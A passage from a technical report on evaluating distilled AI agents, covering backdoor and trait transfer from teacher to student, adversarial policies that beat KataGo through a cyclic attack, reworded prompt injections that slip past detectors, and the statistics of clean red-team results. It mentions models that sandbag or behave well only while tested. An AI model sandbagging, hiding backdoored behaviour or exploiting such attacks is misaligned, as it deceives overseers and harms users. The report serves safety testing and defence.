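These results fit with subliminal learning, since in both cases the hidden behaviour depends on weights that the teacher and student share. But giving the student a fresh start removes only behaviour that the teacher's outputs don't reveal. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, student models learned backdoors even though they started from different models than their teachers. Dong and colleagues found that some traits passed between different families of models, although less cleanly.

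### Ancestry records and comparison students

Developers should record where each model came from: its starting weights, its teachers, all the data it learned from, the standing instructions in that data, and whether it learned from text or probabilities. The record should go back further than the last teacher, because a preference for owls survived ten generations of distillation. Testers can use the record to see which models share a starting point and which standing instructions to try. These include training instructions that the released agent won't normally receive, since a trait may appear only when those instructions are present.

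Testers should then examine teacher and student separately. The student may have learned a backdoor from the data even if the teacher has none, and finding bad behaviour in the teacher doesn't show which inputs will trigger it in the student. If testers suspect a particular trigger, Sumit and colleagues recommend giving both models the same requests with the trigger, with similar strings and with neither, and trying the trigger in several positions. This doesn't help with a trigger that nobody suspects, and researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable.

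A student's weights can provide evidence of hidden behaviour when its answers don't. Amjith and colleagues compared students' weights with those of their starting model and worked out which words the changes made more likely. This identified the inherited trait in nearly every student, without access to the training data. The traits were simple, such as an animal or a colour, so the method may not reveal something as complicated as a plan to deceive. It also requires the starting model's weights, so they are worth keeping.

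Finally, developers can train two more students to compare with the original. One starts from an unrelated model and trains on the same data. The other, a control, starts from the same model as the original but trains on data from a different teacher. If only the original student misbehaves, the cause is probably hidden transfer through shared weights, and a different starting model may fix it. If the student from the unrelated model misbehaves too, the more likely source is the training data or the teacher's probabilities, and developers have to replace the teacher or the data. If the control student also misbehaves, the flaw may have already been in the starting model.

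These comparisons can triple the cost of distillation because they need the full dataset; a trait can go undetected in a small sample. If training uses token probabilities, the unrelated model must also share most of the teacher's token set, which limits the choice of model. Developers who can't afford this for every release could reserve the comparisons for agents that have powerful tools or a teacher from outside the company.

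## Retraining on the failures found and attacking again

When testers find a failure, developers can add it to the training data, retrain the agent and check that the failure is gone. An agent can pass that check and still fail on a slightly different input, as Redwood's classifier did. The best record of repeated rounds of this process comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays better than any human. KataGo learns by the AlphaZero cycle, in which a network learns to imitate its own search, so testers can attack both the distilled network alone and the network amplified by search.

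### How an adversary learns to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the victim. The adversary can only make legal moves. Its trainers can show the victim's network any board position and see the output, but they can't read or change its weights, which stay fixed throughout. An attacker who can run a copy of a released model has much the same access.

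The adversary starts with random weights and plays about a million games against the victim. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat the victim rather than imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers first match it against early, weak versions. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version, and later to the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

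The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, it found a more serious weakness that it could exploit even when KataGo searched ahead.

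In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones join into a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it plays as if the ring were safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. The researchers call this the *cyclic attack*.

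The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and on a public server it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games. It beats KataGo only because it exploits this weakness. A Go expert on the team learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot without a computer's help.

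### Win rates with and without search

A *visit* is one step of KataGo's search, in which it evaluates one new position. With one visit per move, KataGo plays the network's first choice, which is the distilled network on its own. Every further visit adds amplification.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
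| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 128 visits per move. It still loses most of its games to this adversary at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

Search does repair some mistakes. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those positions came from games against an earlier adversary, trained against light search. The final adversary, trained against much heavier search, set traps that took longer to close. On average, the capture came 8.4 moves after the victim's last chance to save the game, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion.

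The network and its amplified form therefore share this weakness, which helps to explain why ordinary training didn't remove it. Training teaches the network to match the search's result, so it can't correct the network's judgment of a position that the search also misjudges. Other attacks work only against the network alone or with little search. A win rate is hard to interpret without the number of search visits, and testers of any distilled agent should say whether they attacked the student alone or with extra computation.

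### Training on known attack positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting some of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. But after more training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

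Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence for another year in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, a retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with a cyclic attack. Another adversary won 91% at 512 visits with a non-cyclic attack that got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo played as if it could take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

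The developers added positions from both attacks to the training data, and by May 2024 the two win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which used a larger, longer ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The paper's introduction reports a 92% win rate for a retuned adversary trained with 8% of the compute used for the defence. It doesn't give the number of visits for that figure, so the other two are safer to compare with later results.

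### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers responded to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues also tried a systematic version, *iterated adversarial training*, which alternates between two steps:

1. The victim trains on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. The adversary trains against a frozen copy of the improved victim until it wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its compute.

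They repeated this nine times. Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and the final victim could also beat all the earlier adversaries. A developer who tested it only on those attacks would have thought the training had worked.

The ninth adversary came after the last round of defence, so no victim had trained against it. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds, used 26% as much compute as the victim's.

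The researchers also trained a separate adversary from an early starting point that didn't yet use the cyclic attack, without access to the victims from earlier rounds. It discovered its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games against the victim at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the victim's compute. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made the victim harder to beat when it searched heavily. They had also made the victim slightly worse at ordinary Go, where it lost 66% of games to the version from before the training.

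All nine adversaries used rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat the others. The victims learned to stop each variant without learning the general rule that a surrounded ring is in danger.

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program secure, but developers would need a way to find them with much less compute. One of their suggestions is relaxed adversarial training, which describes dangerous situations instead of constructing them.

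### A different kind of network

KataGo's convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's lead developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go. With heavy search, it reached about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

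The original adversary had never played this program, yet it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The new program had learned only from games against itself, so it can't have inherited the weakness from KataGo's weights or games. The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program whose only opponent shares a weakness may never learn to correct it.

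*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a network that mixes the two designs. The network was better at recognising rings in 24 games the original adversary had played, though Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable. KataGo has since added support for transformers. Results against old attacks can't show whether the new networks are secure, because an adversary trained against those networks might find a ring they misjudge.

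### Attack cost as a measure of a repair

Each repair of KataGo worked against the attack it was designed for and failed against a new one. An *adaptive attack* is one developed against the specific defended system being tested. Old attacks are still useful for checking that a known failure hasn't come back, but only adaptive attacks can show whether a repair has fixed more than the examples in its training data.

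Since every version of KataGo eventually lost, the useful comparison is how much each one cost to beat. Tseng and colleagues define the robustness of a program π as

R_p(π) = min C(T)

where C(T) is the compute that a training method T uses, and the minimum covers every method that produces an adversary able to beat π in at least a share 1 − *p* of games. The adversary may use no more compute per move than π does. With *p* at 50%, this is the cheapest way to win half the games.

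Nobody can try every method, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on R. If an attack succeeds and takes 1,000 days of computing, beating the program requires at most 1,000 days. A failed attack gives no lower limit, because a better method might have succeeded with less computing.

| Victim | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's total compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|
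| Original KataGo | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on known positions | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds, against the ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds, against the separate adversary | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

These shares depend on which training the researchers count. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version built on earlier adversaries, and the 9% includes their training. The additional training alone took 293 days on one V100, a type of AI chip, which is 0.7% of the 41,511 V100-days spent training the victim. Someone who already has an attack on the previous version can therefore break the repaired one with much less compute than the table suggests. The share for the vision transformer is high mainly because its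 own training was short. The additional training of its adversary took less compute than training the transformer did.

For a language-model agent, testers could measure the money, hours of expert work or number of attempts needed for a successful attack, as Redwood did when it timed its contractors. Testers should report this figure for the first success and for the next success after a repair. If a repair raises the cost of stealing a customer's data from $500 to $5,000, that is a real improvement, but it won't deter a thief who can sell the data for $50,000.

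### What Go can show about language-model agents

Go should be an easy setting for building a secure system. KataGo normally plays far above human level, and an opponent has only a few hundred possible moves each turn. Playing well and resisting attacks are also the same goal in Go, whereas a language model that refuses more attacks may also refuse more legitimate requests. If retraining fails even in Go, developers of agents that read email and browse the web have little reason to expect it to work for them.

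But the comparison has limits. KataGo has to make a move, while an agent can ask for confirmation or pass the task to a person. Language models also learn from a far wider range of material than games against themselves, and developers can give them rules in words. The adversaries could play as many games as they liked against a victim that never changed, whereas a company can limit attempts, close accounts and update its model during an attack. And a lost game of Go is harmless, so these win rates don't measure how often an agent would do something catastrophic.

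Experiments on language models and other systems are therefore better evidence on this point, and they show a similar pattern. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model in a contest with an attacking model, then tested it with attacks that adapt to their target. The training made these attacks much less successful but didn't stop them. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time, down from 45% and 49% against the original model. A third, which uses gradient search, succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. All three methods already existed, and an attacker who studied this particular defence might do better.

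*AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against indirect prompt injection by repeatedly rewording the hidden instruction, without changing its meaning, until it gets past the defence. Developers can train a detector on the reworded attacks, but AutoDojo can then repeat the process against the new detector. The defences that held up best restrict where the details of an action may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent might be allowed to take a payment's account number only from the user, so hidden instructions in an invoice couldn't redirect the money. KataGo can't be protected this way, because losing a ring of stones in Go isn't an action that a rule can block.

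Defences can also create new weaknesses. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended robot software over eight generations, and by the fifth and sixth the attackers had begun to target the new defence itself. In some positions, KataGo's rule against passing forced it to make a move that lost stones when it should have passed, and one adversary learned to set up those positions.

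Image classifiers went through this cycle years earlier. *Position* (2025) recounts how training on simple attacks led to multi-step attacks. Researchers countered these with defensive distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's probabilities to make the student harder to fool, but attackers broke that defense too.

The evidence from Go is too narrow to predict how often a repaired language-model agent will fail. But it does support attacking the agent again after retraining, because in several other kinds of system, attackers who could adapt also got past defences that had stopped earlier attacks.

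### When to stop

Developers can't repeat the process forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. One reasonable version is:

1. Before testing, decide what counts as a successful attack and set a budget well above what a real attacker is likely to spend.
2. Train or recruit several new attackers with different starting points. Some should build on the last successful attack, and others should know nothing about it.
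3. Check that the attackers can break an older version with a known weakness.
4. Let them attack the deployed agent.
5. If any of them succeeds, repair the agent and return to step 2 with new attackers. If all of them fail, stop.

The Go results show how this rule can mislead. Suppose developers had applied it to the victim from the ninth round, running at 4,096 visits, and had counted a win rate above 10% as a successful attack. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against this victim, from different starting points. One won 4% of games and the other 5%, and both had stopped improving. The second had started from the original adversary, which beat the original KataGo 97% of the time, so it would have passed the check in step 3. The developers would have stopped and released the program, even though the ninth adversary won 59% of games against the same victim with the same amount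 of search.

More compute might have helped, since the ninth adversary had used more than the other two. But progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred days of computing, then suddenly found an attack that worked against heavy search. An adversary that has stopped improving may be about to find a stronger attack, or it may be stuck on a poor method while a better one exists.

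Attackers probably got stuck in this way during the nine rounds too. The victims from rounds five, six and eight looked robust because their own adversaries had low win rates, but the ninth adversary later beat all three, even with heavy search. The researchers concluded that those victims had probably been lucky in the adversaries they faced, two of which had also trained for a relatively short time.

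Repeating the process until the agent passes adds another problem. Suppose the repairs never fix a certain weakness, and each new group of attackers has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one of five groups misses it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

So developers who stop at the first clean result have about a two-in-three chance of stopping within five rounds while the weakness remains. They should therefore report how many rounds came before the clean one and what resources each attack used. They could also keep one team out of earlier rounds and give it a larger budget for a final attack. If that team succeeds, its attack becomes training data, and the next final test needs a new team.

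## What a clean test result shows, in numbers

A test campaign has a *clean result* when testers observe no failures. A clean result makes high failure rates implausible, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. An agent that fails once in 1,000 uses will usually pass 100 tests in a row. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that testers can't yet rule out.

### The zero-failure bound

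Suppose an agent fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a clean result would take a lot of luck. Testers usually draw the line at 5% and look for the failure rate at which a clean result has exactly that chance:

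(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, testers can state with 95% confidence after 300 clean tests that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would have no failures. The probability that this particular agent's rate is below 1% is a different quantity, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

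Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use in drug regulation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting series of operations without a death. They recommend it for more than 30 patients. For fewer, the exact formula is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this formula to a policy that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, and finds that the agent's failure rate could be as high as 25.9%.

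*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the bound for several public safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest test Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions, and passing them all lowers the bound to 0.14%, or about 1,400 failures in a million uses.

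A low failure rate per action can also make at least one failure nearly certain over many actions. It takes about 600 clean tests to show that an agent fails on fewer than 0.5% of its actions. As *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out, an agent with a 0.5% failure rate would make five mistakes on average in 1,000 actions and have a 99.3% chance of making at least one.

Testers can avoid this problem by counting whole tasks instead of single actions. *CORE-RL* (2026) counts each complete run of a simulated robot as one trial and calculates that about 45 clean runs show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 95% would take 59 runs.

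### How often an unsafe model passes

The same formula gives the chance of *false certification*, where a model with an unacceptable failure rate passes a test. StrongREJECT, another public safety test, has 313 prompts. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 passes all of them with probability 0.999³¹³, or 73%. Cutting that chance to 5% would take 2,995 prompts, and cutting it to 1% would take 4,603. If the model fails on one prompt in 100, 299 prompts are enough to cut the chance to 5%.

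The table shows the chance of a clean result for models with different failure rates. Student B, which deletes a user's files on one request in a million, is in the last row.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
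| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, 10,000 tests have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. Kaur concludes that public tests are large enough to detect common kinds of harm but far too small to detect rare ones.

### Failure rates too low to show by testing

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical equipment in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. An agent that handles ten million requests a day and fails on one in a billion would fail about every 100 days.

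Ray and Thakkar (2026) use the rule of three in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* to calculate that testers need about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion. At one cent per run, testing an agent this way would cost $30 million before anyone judged the results. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

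Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system will keep working after it has run without failure for *t*₀ hours. Under a simple model in which failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance that it lasts another *t* hours is

R(*t*) = [(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ

where *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed about the failure rate before the test. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, this becomes *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who expects it to last a million hours must have other good reasons to believe so.

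A developer's record is only weak evidence that its next system will meet its requirement. If we know nothing about a development method beforehand, and all *n* systems it has produced met their requirement, the estimated chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, this is 21/22, which leaves about a 4.5% chance that the next system falls short. Importance sampling can reduce the number of test runs needed by testing dangerous inputs more often and then correcting for their overrepresentation.

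### What a failed attack is worth

The numbers above are for tests that aren't aimed at the agent's weak points. A skilled red team looks for those points, so a campaign in which it finds no failures can be as strong evidence as the agent passing thousands of fixed prompts.

Kaur measures this by how far the result should change the odds that a model is unsafe. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that the same campaign succeeds against an acceptable one. The second number usually isn't zero, because acceptable models make minor mistakes and judges raise false alarms. If *n* independent campaigns all find nothing, then

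new odds = old odds × [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Kaur expresses the change in bits, with each bit of evidence for safety halving the odds that the model is unsafe:

evidence = *n* × log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]

Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsafe model then has a 10% chance of surviving the campaign and an acceptable model has a 90% chance, so if the red team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are divided by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. If the test used fixed prompts instead, and an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 tries and an acceptable one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to provide the same evidence.

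Another team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but it succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones. Its campaigns therefore fail against 10% of unsafe models and 15% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by only a third. Five failed campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence. If both success rates were 90%, failed campaigns would provide no evidence.

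| Tests, all clean | Success against unsafe models (*q*₁) | Success against acceptable models (*q*₀) | Evidence for safety | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 bits | About 1 in 59,000 |

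A red team's success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to determine how much a clean result means. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and no published red team has shown that it performs this well.

How much evidence developers need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either. The regulator should approve the release only once the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. With fixed prompts, this takes 915 clean answers if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If the unsafe model fails on 0.01% and the acceptable one on half as many, it takes 92,097. Three red-team campaigns that find no failure would also be enough, if a campaign has a 90% chance of finding one in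 an unsafe model and a 10% chance in an acceptable one.

A campaign counts as one trial, meaning one attempt to break the model, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last. A second trial requires another tester to start over without seeing the first one's notes. Counting every message as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

These odds compare two failure rates and don't account for how severe a failure is. If a model fails on one of 520 prompts, that is evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, because we would expect about three failures at the lower rate and five at the higher. But if that one failure was catastrophic, it is unacceptable whichever rate the odds favor.

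### Measuring the red team

To estimate *q*₁, developers need models they know are unsafe, such as copies with planted flaws. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

Testing only a handful of copies gives rough estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀. Suppose a red team succeeds against nine of ten flawed copies and one of ten acceptable ones. The estimates are 90% for *q*₁ and 10% for *q*₀, but at 95% confidence for each rate, *q*₁ could be as low as 61% and *q*₀ as high as 39%. At those limits, a failed campaign would provide 0.6 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

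The flawed copies may also be easier to break than a naturally unsafe model. If an unsafe model recognises a test and behaves well until it ends, the true *q*₁ will be lower than the measured one. Only one of three adversaries regularly beat the ninth-round KataGo program when it searched heavily, which suggests how low *q*₁ could be. If one campaign in three succeeds against a vulnerable program, a failed campaign lowers the odds of a vulnerability by at most a third.

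Measuring *q*₀ is harder, because developers need models they already know are acceptable, and that is what the test is meant to determine. They can use an upper limit for *q*₀ instead, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence, but they can't leave *q*₀ out. Taylor and colleagues' investigators at first flagged every harmless model but only one of the two that were sandbagging. If those were their true flagging rates, a clean result would mean that the model was certainly sandbagging.

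### Agents that act in several steps

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what a clean result means when an agent needs several steps to do serious harm and may get many chances to try. Testers divide a dangerous task into milestones, place the agent at the start of each one, and see whether it can complete that part. The result is clean if the agent never completes a milestone.

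Suppose that to steal a database, an agent has to find a password, log in, copy the data and send it out. If every failure locks it out and forces it to find a new password, it needs four successes in a row. But if it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, however many times it fails along the way.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied both assumptions to a published evaluation in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make after release before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. An attempt means one try at one milestone. They used 97.5% confidence, so the highest success rate *p* that fits the record, if all four milestones are equally hard, comes from

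(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.025

This gives *p* ≈ 8.8%. If failures erase all progress, the run of four successes can end at the fourth attempt, the fifth, or any later one up to the last attempt, *B*. There are *B* − 3 such places, so

chance of completing the task ≤ (*B* − 3)*p*⁴

Since *p*⁴ is about 0.00006, the chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This limit also holds when the milestones differ in difficulty. A computer-assisted calculation raised it to 185.

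If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11.

The difference grows with longer use. As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if failures erase all progress, but multiplies it by up to 16 if the agent keeps its progress. To show that an agent has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, testers need about 1,200 clean attempts if failures erase progress and 16 million if they don't.

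Many agents fall between these extremes. For example, a crash may wipe an agent's working memory but leave its saved files. Testers should therefore find out what the agent keeps after each kind of failure. If it can save its progress at some points, they should concentrate on the longest stretches between those points, because the agent will probably get through the short ones with enough attempts.

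The calculation also assumes that success rates at the tested milestones will be no higher after release than in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this. An agent that learns from its failures may do better on its tenth attempt than on its first, or find a route that skips a milestone.

The limit can also fail when successes share a cause. Suppose one in 100 users gives an agent an administrator's password, which lets it pass every milestone, while agents without it always fail. In separate tests with randomly chosen users, the agent passes each milestone 1% of the time. But an agent that keeps its progress would complete two milestones in two attempts for the same user once in 100 runs, rather than the once in 10,000 expected if the attempts were independent.

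### Dependent tests

Tests with fixed prompts can also share a cause. Many safety tests contain groups of prompts that reword the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A common correction is

effective number of tests = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 153 independent prompts. The bound after a clean result then rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

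Sampling several answers to the same prompt causes similar confusion. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than answers. Kaur points out that we can't calculate the failure rate per answer from these figures, although that is the rate users experience.

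Developers can multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and a monitor misses one case of misbehaviour in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million tasks if the failures are independent, but the rate could be one in 1,000 if the monitor misses exactly the cases that make the agent misbehave. Butler and Finelli found the same problem in flight computers that take a vote among three separately written programs. With typical figures, the chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as 1% if they don't. Showing by experiment that two programs almost never fail together takes as many tests as showing that the whole system almost never fails.

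### Changed inputs

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. An agent that fails whenever the date is later than 2027 can pass a billion tests in 2026 and still fail every time from 2028 on. A clean result limits the failure rate after release only if there is some reason to think that the inputs then will resemble the test inputs.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real requests, by two measures of similarity. Most of the real requests came from ordinary users, so this difference matters less for deliberate attacks. The test prompts may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

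*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that tests with a human reviewer measure how often an agent fails under review, but its operator needs to know how often it will fail without review. Supervision can also change the inputs, since people may send the agent only easy tasks while they are still checking its work.

### A judge that misses failures

If a judge notices a share *s* of real failures, a clean result limits only the failures it would have noticed. The corrected bound is

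*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *s*)

If the judge misses 30% of failures, the bound after 520 clean tests rises from 0.57% to about 0.8%. This calculation assumes that the judge misses failures at random. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, such as a summary that leaves out one urgent email, then *s* is zero for that kind and the tests give no bound on its rate.

The judge's reliability matters more in larger test campaigns. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observes that faster computers had made very long tests practical, but that doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted. Even if an automated judge raised a false alarm once in a million runs, people would have to check 3,000 transcripts after three billion runs.

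### A model compressed after testing

The bound applies only to the version that the testers ran. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair to a program can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and that only a long period of running without failure can restore confidence. Compressing a model can also weaken its refusals, so a developer can't assume that the original model's bound holds for the compressed one.

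The developer could try to extend it by comparing the two models on the same inputs. The copy's failure rate can't exceed

*p*_original + *d*

where *d* is the share of inputs on which the original passes and the copy fails. If both models pass the same 2,100 tests, the bounds on *p*_original and *d* are each 0.14%, so the copy's bound is 0.28%, with somewhat less than 95% confidence. But the copy's own 2,100 clean results already give a bound of 0.14% with full 95% confidence. It is therefore better to test the compressed model directly.

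## Estimating failures too rare to sample

The 3/*n* bound uses only whether each test passed or failed, so it takes about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate below one in a billion. Testers can learn more from each run by choosing inputs likely to cause failures and correcting for that choice, or by measuring how close the model came to failing.

*Low-probability estimation* means estimating how often a model fails when failures are too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Researchers had already studied the problem for image classifiers when Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined it for language models. The tester specifies a distribution D of inputs and a test C that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then estimates

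Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

where M is the model. Ordinary sampling gives a good estimate if this probability is well above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples. If it is far below 1/*n*, the sample almost always contains no failures, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and weights each failure to correct for the change. If an input has probability *p*(x) in D and *q*(x) in the new distribution, a failure on it gets weight *p*(x)/*q*(x) instead of 1. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

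Suppose an agent deletes a user's files only when a request is in German, mentions a backup and includes an attachment. Each feature occurs in 1% of requests, independently of the others, so the agent fails on one request in a million. A tester who suspects these features writes requests in which each occurs half the time, independently of the others, and the agent fails one test in eight. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. If the agent fails 100 of 800 tests, the estimate is 100 × 0.000008 / 800, or one in a million, which is correct. Ordinary sampling would need about 114 million requests to be as precise.

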